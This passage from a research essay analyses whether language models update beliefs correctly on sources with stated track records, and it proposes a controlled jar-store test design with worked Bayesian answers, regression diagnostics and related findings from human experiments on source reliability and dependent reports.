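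The same measurements give a rough check on whether the updates were the right size. A source that is right 90% of the time should raise the log odds of its answer by 3.3 on the questions with four options and by 3.6 on those with five. Reliable sources that endorsed a wrong option raised Llama's log odds by 6.5 on average. With four options, that would be correct for a source that is right 99.5% of the time, which may be realistic for a textbook, but these sources also included ones with a stated 90% record. An unsupported claim from the user raised the log odds by 5.6, which would be correct only if the user were right about 99% of the time.

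Qwen's log odds rose by 25 for reliable sources, which multiplies the odds by about 70 billion, more than any source could justify. A likelier explanation than excessive trust is that Qwen gives nearly all its probability to one option letter at a time, so changing its answer produces an enormous change in log odds. Llama's figures may be inflated for the same reason, and they are weaker evidence of excessive trust than they first appear.

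### A record for a source that reports a probability

A source can also report a probability instead of a verdict. In the coin experiments from *Same Answer, Different Future*, some prompts state that a source's earlier reports "were judged accurate" 95% or 55% of the time, then give the source's probability of heads on the next toss.

It isn't obvious what a 55% record means for such a report. One reading is that the stated figure has a 55% chance of being the coin's true rate of heads and otherwise carries no information. If the source reports 0.75 and every rate was equally probable beforehand, the observer should predict heads with probability 0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.50, or about 0.64. With a 95% record, the probability should be about 0.74.

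Further tosses should quickly outweigh the source's claim. Suppose the next 16 tosses contain only four heads. This sequence is about 1,700 times less probable if the rate is 0.75 than if every bias is equally probable. The chance that a source that is right 95% of the time was right here falls to about 1%, and the predicted chance of heads on the next toss falls to 0.28. The prediction is practically the same for a source that is right 55% of the time, so the source's record should hardly matter after these tosses, although it should matter a great deal before them.

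The models did not treat a reported rate in this way. How firmly they held to it depended on whether they were asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability of heads on the next one, though an ideal observer would give equivalent answers to both questions. In one comparison, new tosses had no effect on a reported rate under one question, while under the other the rate carried as much weight as 54 tosses. At that weight, a reported rate of 0.75 would still leave the prediction near 0.64 after four heads in 16 tosses, far above the 0.28 that the evidence supports.

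The effect of a report also depended on how the experimenters measured the model's belief. Llama-3.1-8B's written estimates followed the rate the source gave, but the probabilities it assigned to H and T as the next token barely changed with that rate. Those probabilities did follow a written-out record of 64 tosses.

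## What a controlled test of source reliability needs

Kim and colleagues compared reputable and anonymous sources, but GPT-4o wrote a separate passage for each, so the wording changed with the source. Their prompt gave GPT-4o sample passages to imitate. In one pair, about soils that contain aluminium and silicon compounds, a peer-reviewed study "provides detailed analysis and evidence", while in the less credible version a gardening enthusiast's blog post "mentions" a link with volcanic ash, "based on their personal observations and informal tests".

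The credible passage has 37 words and the other has 27. Their claims also differ. According to the study, soils formed from volcanic ash predominantly contain these compounds, whereas according to the blog post, soils rich in them often come from volcanic ash. If nearly every soil contained these compounds, the study would be right and the blog post wrong.

In another sample pair, a professor's paper is described as "documenting" the change of lead into gold, while an anonymous blog post only "claims" to have done it. "Documenting" implies that the change took place. Small differences in wording can affect models' answers. Jhang cites a 2023 finding by Zhou and colleagues that adding "I'm sure" or "I've heard it's" to a question changes how often models answer it correctly.

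Any of these differences could explain part of the gap in confidence between reputable and anonymous sources, so an experimenter has to rule them out to isolate the effect of the source.

### One claim and a known starting point

The simplest way to control for wording is to use the same claim in every prompt, introduced by the same verb, such as "says". Wording then can't explain a difference between sources. The question should also stay the same and ask for the probability of one statement, so that the model can't switch to a new answer.

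A controlled test should use invented facts, because a model may already know real ones and have little use for the source. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes an experiment set in the fictional village of Harrow, where two informants, Oren and Teo, forecast the level of the river each week. Every prompt includes a log of their forecasts and the outcomes over twenty weeks, in which one informant is right 18 times and the other 10. The experimenters varied which name had the better record, so a preference for one name can't explain the result. Six models rated claims about the village, each endorsed by Oren, Teo or nobody.

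Some of these claims blame spirits for events such as a recurring fever. With no endorsement, the models rated them between 0 and 7 out of 100, and how much an endorsement should change a rating depends heavily on where in this range it starts. An endorsement from a source that is right 90% of the time should raise a credence from 0.07 to 0.40, but from 0.001 to only 0.009. Stating a base rate in the prompt can give every model the same starting point, but the experimenter should still ask for the prior, because a model may not adopt the base rate.

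### Verdicts, labels and records

If every source supports the claim, a model can pass the test by giving a high probability whenever the prompt contains words or figures that suggest quality. Kim and colleagues' experiment has this weakness because both kinds of source always gave the correct answer. Adding sources that deny the claim fixes this, because the model should then give the claim a lower probability when the source denying it has a better record.

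Professors usually have better track records than anonymous callers, so a test that preserves this difference can't show whether a model responds to the title or the track record. The experimenter should give both kinds of source the same range of track records, which means including some professors who are usually wrong.

An informant's title can reasonably affect how much a model trusts them when their record is short, but it should make almost no difference when the record is long. Suppose I start out trusting a professor as if I had seen them get 8 of 10 verdicts right, and an anonymous caller as if I had seen them get 5 of 10 right. If each then gets 18 out of 20 right, I would expect the professor to be right 87% of the time and the caller 77%. If each instead gets 9,500 out of 10,000 right, both figures are about 95%. The experiment also varies the informants' own accounts of how they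 make their forecasts, and a model could reasonably consider these too, because the Harrow log covers only 20 weeks.

A source's record is evidence mainly of its reliability on the kind of question the record covers. In Harrow, the models have to judge how far skill at forecasting river levels carries over to explaining a fever, and nobody can calculate the right answer. In an exact test, the record has to cover questions of the same kind as the hypothesis. A few extra prompts can give the source an equally good record on something unrelated, such as predicting train delays. If the unrelated record has as much effect as the relevant one, the model is reacting to the percentage regardless of what it measures.

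Some prompts should describe the source and its record but give no verdict on the hypothesis, so that any change in the answer comes from the description. A neutral sentence can replace the verdict to keep the length the same. *Same Answer, Different Future* uses a placebo of this kind, replacing new coin tosses with 26 tokens about a town library.

The position of the source in the prompt could matter too. Jhang cites Hovland and Weiss's finding that people initially discount information from an untrustworthy source, but that this discount fades over time. A language model might also discount the information less when a lot of text separates the source from the question. The experimenter should keep the distance between the source and the question fixed, and put the source before the claim in half the prompts and after it in the rest.

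### A complete small design

A prompt that meets these requirements could read:

> A store holds 1,000 sealed jars, and 300 of them contain blue powder. A clerk picks jar 417 at random. Professor Maro has judged thousands of jars from this store without opening them. Her verdict was right for 95% of the jars with blue powder and for 95% of the jars without it. She says that jar 417 contains blue powder. What is the probability that jar 417 contains blue powder?

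A source who always gives the more common answer can look accurate overall, so the test needs to give her accuracy separately for jars with and without the powder.

Each item needs 27 prompts. One has no source and measures the prior. Twenty cover every combination of five track records (95%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 5%), two verdicts and two source labels, "Professor Maro" and "an anonymous caller". Two introduce a source without a verdict, one for each label. The last four give the source a 95% track record on train delays, one for each combination of verdict and label. With 200 items about different places and objects, the test needs 5,400 prompts for each model and elicitation method.

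The table shows the correct answers for a prior of 0.30, calculated using the rule for yes/no sources in the first section. It also shows the answers that three faulty strategies would produce after a "yes".

| Stated record | Correct after "yes" | Correct after "no" | Copies the percentage | Ignores the record | Treats a poor record as no information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
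| 75% | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A model that ignores the record would give the same figure in every row, though it need not be 0.70. A model that follows labels would give one figure for the professor and another for the caller, whatever their records. The clearest sign of following labels is giving more weight to a professor with a 5% record than to a caller with a 95% record.

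Copying the source's stated reliability is harder to detect because it puts the answers in the right order. With a prior of 0.50, the copied answers would also be correct, so an experiment that used only even odds could not distinguish copying from Bayesian updating. Half of the items should therefore have a base rate of 0.70. The correct answers after a "yes" are then 0.98, 0.88, 0.70, 0.44 and 0.11, while a model that copies would give the same answers as it did with a prior of 0.50.

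One equation can separate most of these habits. Let $\Delta$ be the change in log odds from the model's own prior, and $r$ the stated record. Let $s$ be 1 for a "yes" and −1 for a "no", and let $\ell$ be 1 for the professor and −1 for the caller. The experimenter fits

$$\Delta = \alpha + \beta\, s \log\frac{r}{1-r} + \gamma\, s + \delta\, s\,\ell.$$

A perfect Bayesian has $\beta = 1$ and all other coefficients equal to zero. A positive $\gamma$ means the model follows the verdict regardless of the record, and a positive $\delta$ means it follows the professor more than the caller. A model that copies also has $\beta = 1$, but its $\alpha$ is 0.85 when the base rate is 0.30 and −0.85 when it is 0.70. These two values of $\alpha$ cancel out in a pooled analysis, so the experimenter should fit the equation separately for each base rate.

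The design needs sources with records below chance, as results from two open-weight models show. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave a Qwen and a Gemma model hints on four-option questions, from sources with nine stated accuracies between 0% and 100%. A hint from a source with 25% accuracy, which is chance, should have no effect, and a hint from a less accurate source should push the model away from the hinted option. On average, both models moved towards the hinted option even when the stated accuracy was at or below chance. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.89 to the log odds of the hinted option, but it added only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma.

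With the equation adapted to four options, $\beta$ is roughly 0.25 for Qwen and 0.07 for Gemma, and $\gamma$ is positive for both. Comparing a 95% source with a 50% source could have shown a difference in the right direction but missed that the models also followed sources that were less accurate than chance. The same paper shows that a simple reward for following hints during training can make a model respond to a source that supplies no information.

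### Measuring and analysing the answers

The test needs to measure a model's belief in at least two ways, such as asking it to write a probability and reading the token probabilities of "True" and "False", because an impressive description of the source might affect only the number the model writes. The token probabilities are meaningful only if the model is likely to answer with one of those words. *Same Answer, Different Future* interprets token probabilities only when the permitted answers together have at least 0.3 of the total probability.

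A controlled test should also check whether the form of the record matters. The nine models in that paper saw 64 coin tosses, either written out in full or summarized as a count, and then saw new tosses. Judging by how much the new tosses moved their estimates, the models treated the old ones as equivalent to 20 to 53 tosses when they were written out, and to 9 to 151 when they were summarized. An ideal observer would treat them as 64 tosses in both cases. A log of forecasts like the one in Harrow may therefore affect a model differently from a stated percentage, even if both contain the same information.

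The experimenter should compare each answer with the same item's prior. The 27 prompts for one item share a story, so their answers are not independent, and the experimenter should resample whole items to calculate confidence intervals. The correct change is zero when the source has a 50% record or the prompt gives no verdict. In those cases, only an equivalence test can support the conclusion that the model responded correctly.

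### When the source's reliability is unknown

In ordinary life, we are seldom given a source's reliability as a percentage, and a surprising claim can make us doubt the person who made it. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple model of this by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. In the model, a source is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and answers as if by tossing a coin.

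Let $h$ be the prior of the hypothesis and $\rho$ the prior probability that the source is reliable. If the hypothesis is true, the source says yes with probability $\rho + (1-\rho)/2$, because a reliable source always says yes and an unreliable one does so half the time. If it is false, only an unreliable source can say yes, and the probability is $(1-\rho)/2$. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(H \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{h\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{2}\right)}{h\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{2}}, \qquad P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{h\rho}{h\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

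With $h = 0.30$ and $\rho = 0.50$, the denominator is 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40. A "yes" raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.30 to 0.225/0.40, or 0.56. It also lowers the probability that the source is reliable from 0.50 to 0.15/0.40, or 0.375, because a reliable source would say yes to this question only 30% of the time, while a coin-tosser would do so 50% of the time. A "no" lowers the probability of the hypothesis to 0.125 and raises trust to 0.58. In general, a "yes" raises trust if the hypothesis was more likely than not, and lowers it if the hypothesis was less likely than not.

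A source with a known record of 75% also moves the hypothesis from 0.30 to 0.56, so a single report can't show whether a model is updating its trust, but a second claim by the same source can. Suppose the source whose reliability is uncertain next says yes to an unrelated question with a prior of 0.50. The probability of yes should then be 0.69 if the source's first claim had a prior of 0.30, and 0.82 if it had a prior of 0.90. With the known 75% source, it should be 0.75 in both cases.

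The jar store scenario can be adapted for this. The prompt would state that half the inspectors use an instrument that is never wrong, the other half toss a coin, and nobody knows which kind of inspector Maro is. The model would answer questions about the jar, Maro and her verdict on a second jar, each in a separate prompt. Each question would have an exact answer.

An experiment in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* comes close to a controlled test of source reliability. A model has to judge which of two urns a chip came from, and a reporter announces the colour of another chip. The reporter tells the truth 80% of the time, but the prompt doesn't give this figure. The experimenters separately ask the model how reliable it thinks the reporter is, so they can check whether the weight it gives the report matches its stated trust. They can't calculate how much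 trust would be correct, because nothing in the prompt determines it.

### How people judge claims and their sources

Collins and colleagues tested this two-way relationship in people. Participants in their first experiment rated how convincing a claim was on a scale from 0 to 10, then rated it again after imagining that a certain person had made it. For instance, a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict recommended either valium or, more believably, plenty of fluids for a severe cough. Reliable sources raised the ratings by 1.84 points on average, and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.72. With a new group of participants, the changes were +2.23 and −1.73.

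The drop after an unreliable source fits a model by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere better than Bovens and Hartmann's rival model, which cannot explain it because a "yes" there can never lower the probability of the hypothesis. Olsson and Angere let a source's reliability lie anywhere from always right to always wrong, so a report can be evidence for the opposite. For example, if a source is equally likely to be right 95%, 50% or 5% of the time, and it first says "yes" to a question with a prior of 0.30, the probability of that hypothesis stays at 0.30, but 5% becomes the most likely of the three rates. If the source then says "yes" to a question with a prior of 0.50, the probability of that hypothesis should fall to 0.39.

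However, these experiments may not show that people treat unreliable sources this way in general. *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2015), a conference paper on the same project, lists all the sources, including an oven salesperson working on commission, a used-car salesperson and a five-year-old with a toy weather station. The salespeople have a motive to mislead, whereas the child is a poor judge of temperature. An average over all the sources can't show which kind made people less convinced. Participants also had to infer each source's record from a job or a habit, which is the same problem that the labels have in tests of language models.

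Other participants rated the source before and after hearing the claim. Expected claims raised its perceived reliability by 0.45 points, and unexpected ones lowered it by 1.12. In the repeat with new participants, expected claims raised it by 0.51 points. Unexpected claims lowered it by only 0.2 points, and the interval (−0.64 to +0.22) was too wide to tell whether they had any effect.

The 416 participants in the last experiment were told nothing about reliability. One group read an expected claim by a person, another read an unexpected one, and both then rated a neutral claim by the same person, such as that a new medicine prevents heart attacks. Compared with ratings after an unexpected claim, ratings were 0.64 points higher after an expected claim and 0.56 points higher in a third group that read only the neutral claim. Collins and colleagues say the second difference suggests that people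 took the source's claim as evidence that the opposite was true, but they draw no firm conclusion. Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts the same pattern if, as seems likely, the third group also read who was making the neutral claim, because an unlikely claim reduces trust in the source and so weakens its next claim.

This last procedure would work well for language models. It measures a change in trust without asking the model about trust, so the model can't produce the right pattern just by describing itself as sceptical.

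### Reports that copy one another

So far each source has reached its verdict alone. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time and both say yes. From a prior of 0.30, two independent verdicts should raise the probability to 0.87. If the second source merely copied the first, it adds nothing and the correct figure is 0.63. If there is a 50% chance that it copied, the combined likelihood ratio is

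$$\frac{0.8 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8)}{0.2 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2)} = 6,$$

and the probability should be 0.72. If the second source disagrees, it can't have copied, and the two verdicts cancel out however likely copying was beforehand. The chance of copying should therefore affect a model's response to agreement but not its response to disagreement.

Sources can also be dependent without communicating. Two inspectors from the same training school might both be reliable or both be guessing. If each possibility has a probability of 0.50, two "yes" verdicts should raise a prior of 0.30 to 0.68. If the inspectors' reliability were independent, the same verdicts should raise it to 0.79.

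People notice when one source depends on another, but may not take this into account when they update their beliefs. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2025), in *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, asked 465 people to imagine investigating a warehouse fire that had a 50% chance of being arson. An expert called Eric reported arson. Participants could choose to hear next from Robert, who had read Eric's report, or from Jimmy, who had not. They strongly preferred Jimmy, except when both men worked for different companies from Eric's and had examined different evidence. In that case, many thought the two reports equally valuable. But when participants heard the reports, Jimmy's did not change their beliefs more than Robert's.

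Madsen and colleagues suggest that their procedure may explain the equal updates, because participants read both reports and had to imagine not having seen Robert's. A simpler explanation may be the wording of the question about Jimmy's report. The paper's example of that question describes him as someone who "has seen Eric's report before making his own report". If participants read those words, the question contradicted what they had learned about Jimmy earlier. An experimenter who adapts this design for language models should have a program check that every prompt describes the dependence correctly.

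### Artificial items and ordinary text

Someone could object that the jar test is a poor guide to how language models behave in ordinary use. Search results don't come with a stated accuracy rate. A prompt full of percentages looks like a textbook exercise, so a model may apply a formula that it would never apply to a news article. The test also omits a large part of the skill, judging whether a website is reliable in the first place.

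I think the objection is right that getting the jars right shows only that a model can use a stated record, and that the model may still trust the wrong websites. A failure is more informative, though not conclusive. If a model follows a source with a 5% record when the prompt gives the record and asks for nothing else, it is not using reliability even in the easiest case. It could still do reasonably well on real websites if training has taught it which ones tend to be right.

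Experimenters can also pair the artificial items with natural text. Jhang's everyday scenes would suit this if "Someone said that" were replaced by a source with a stated track record. Collins and colleagues distinguish a source whose endorsement is itself the evidence from one that passes on evidence, such as a laboratory reporting a test result. The source in these scenes would be the second kind, because it would report a fact that bears on the hypothesis.

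Nobody knows how far a probability should move in such a scene, but the model's own answers imply a figure. Call the new fact $U$. If the report bears on the hypothesis only through $U$, then

$$P(H \mid \text{report}) = P(H \mid U)\,P(U \mid \text{report}) + P(H \mid \neg U)\,P(\neg U \mid \text{report}).$$

Suppose a model assigns a hypothesis a probability of 0.60, or 0.85 given that $U$ is true, and assigns $U$ a probability of 0.40. To be coherent, it must assign the hypothesis 0.43 given that $U$ is false. If a source that is right 75% of the time reports $U$, the probability of $U$ should rise to 0.67 and that of the hypothesis to 0.71. The hypothesis should stay at 0.60 if the source is right 50% of the time, and fall to 0.51 if it is right 25% of the time.

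These targets depend on the model's own judgements about the scene, which may be poor, so they test only whether it discounts a report consistently. If a model passes the jar test but fails this one, it probably can use a source's record but does not do so in ordinary prose. If it fails both in the same way, for example by following sources that are usually wrong, the jar test's artificial format is unlikely to be the cause.
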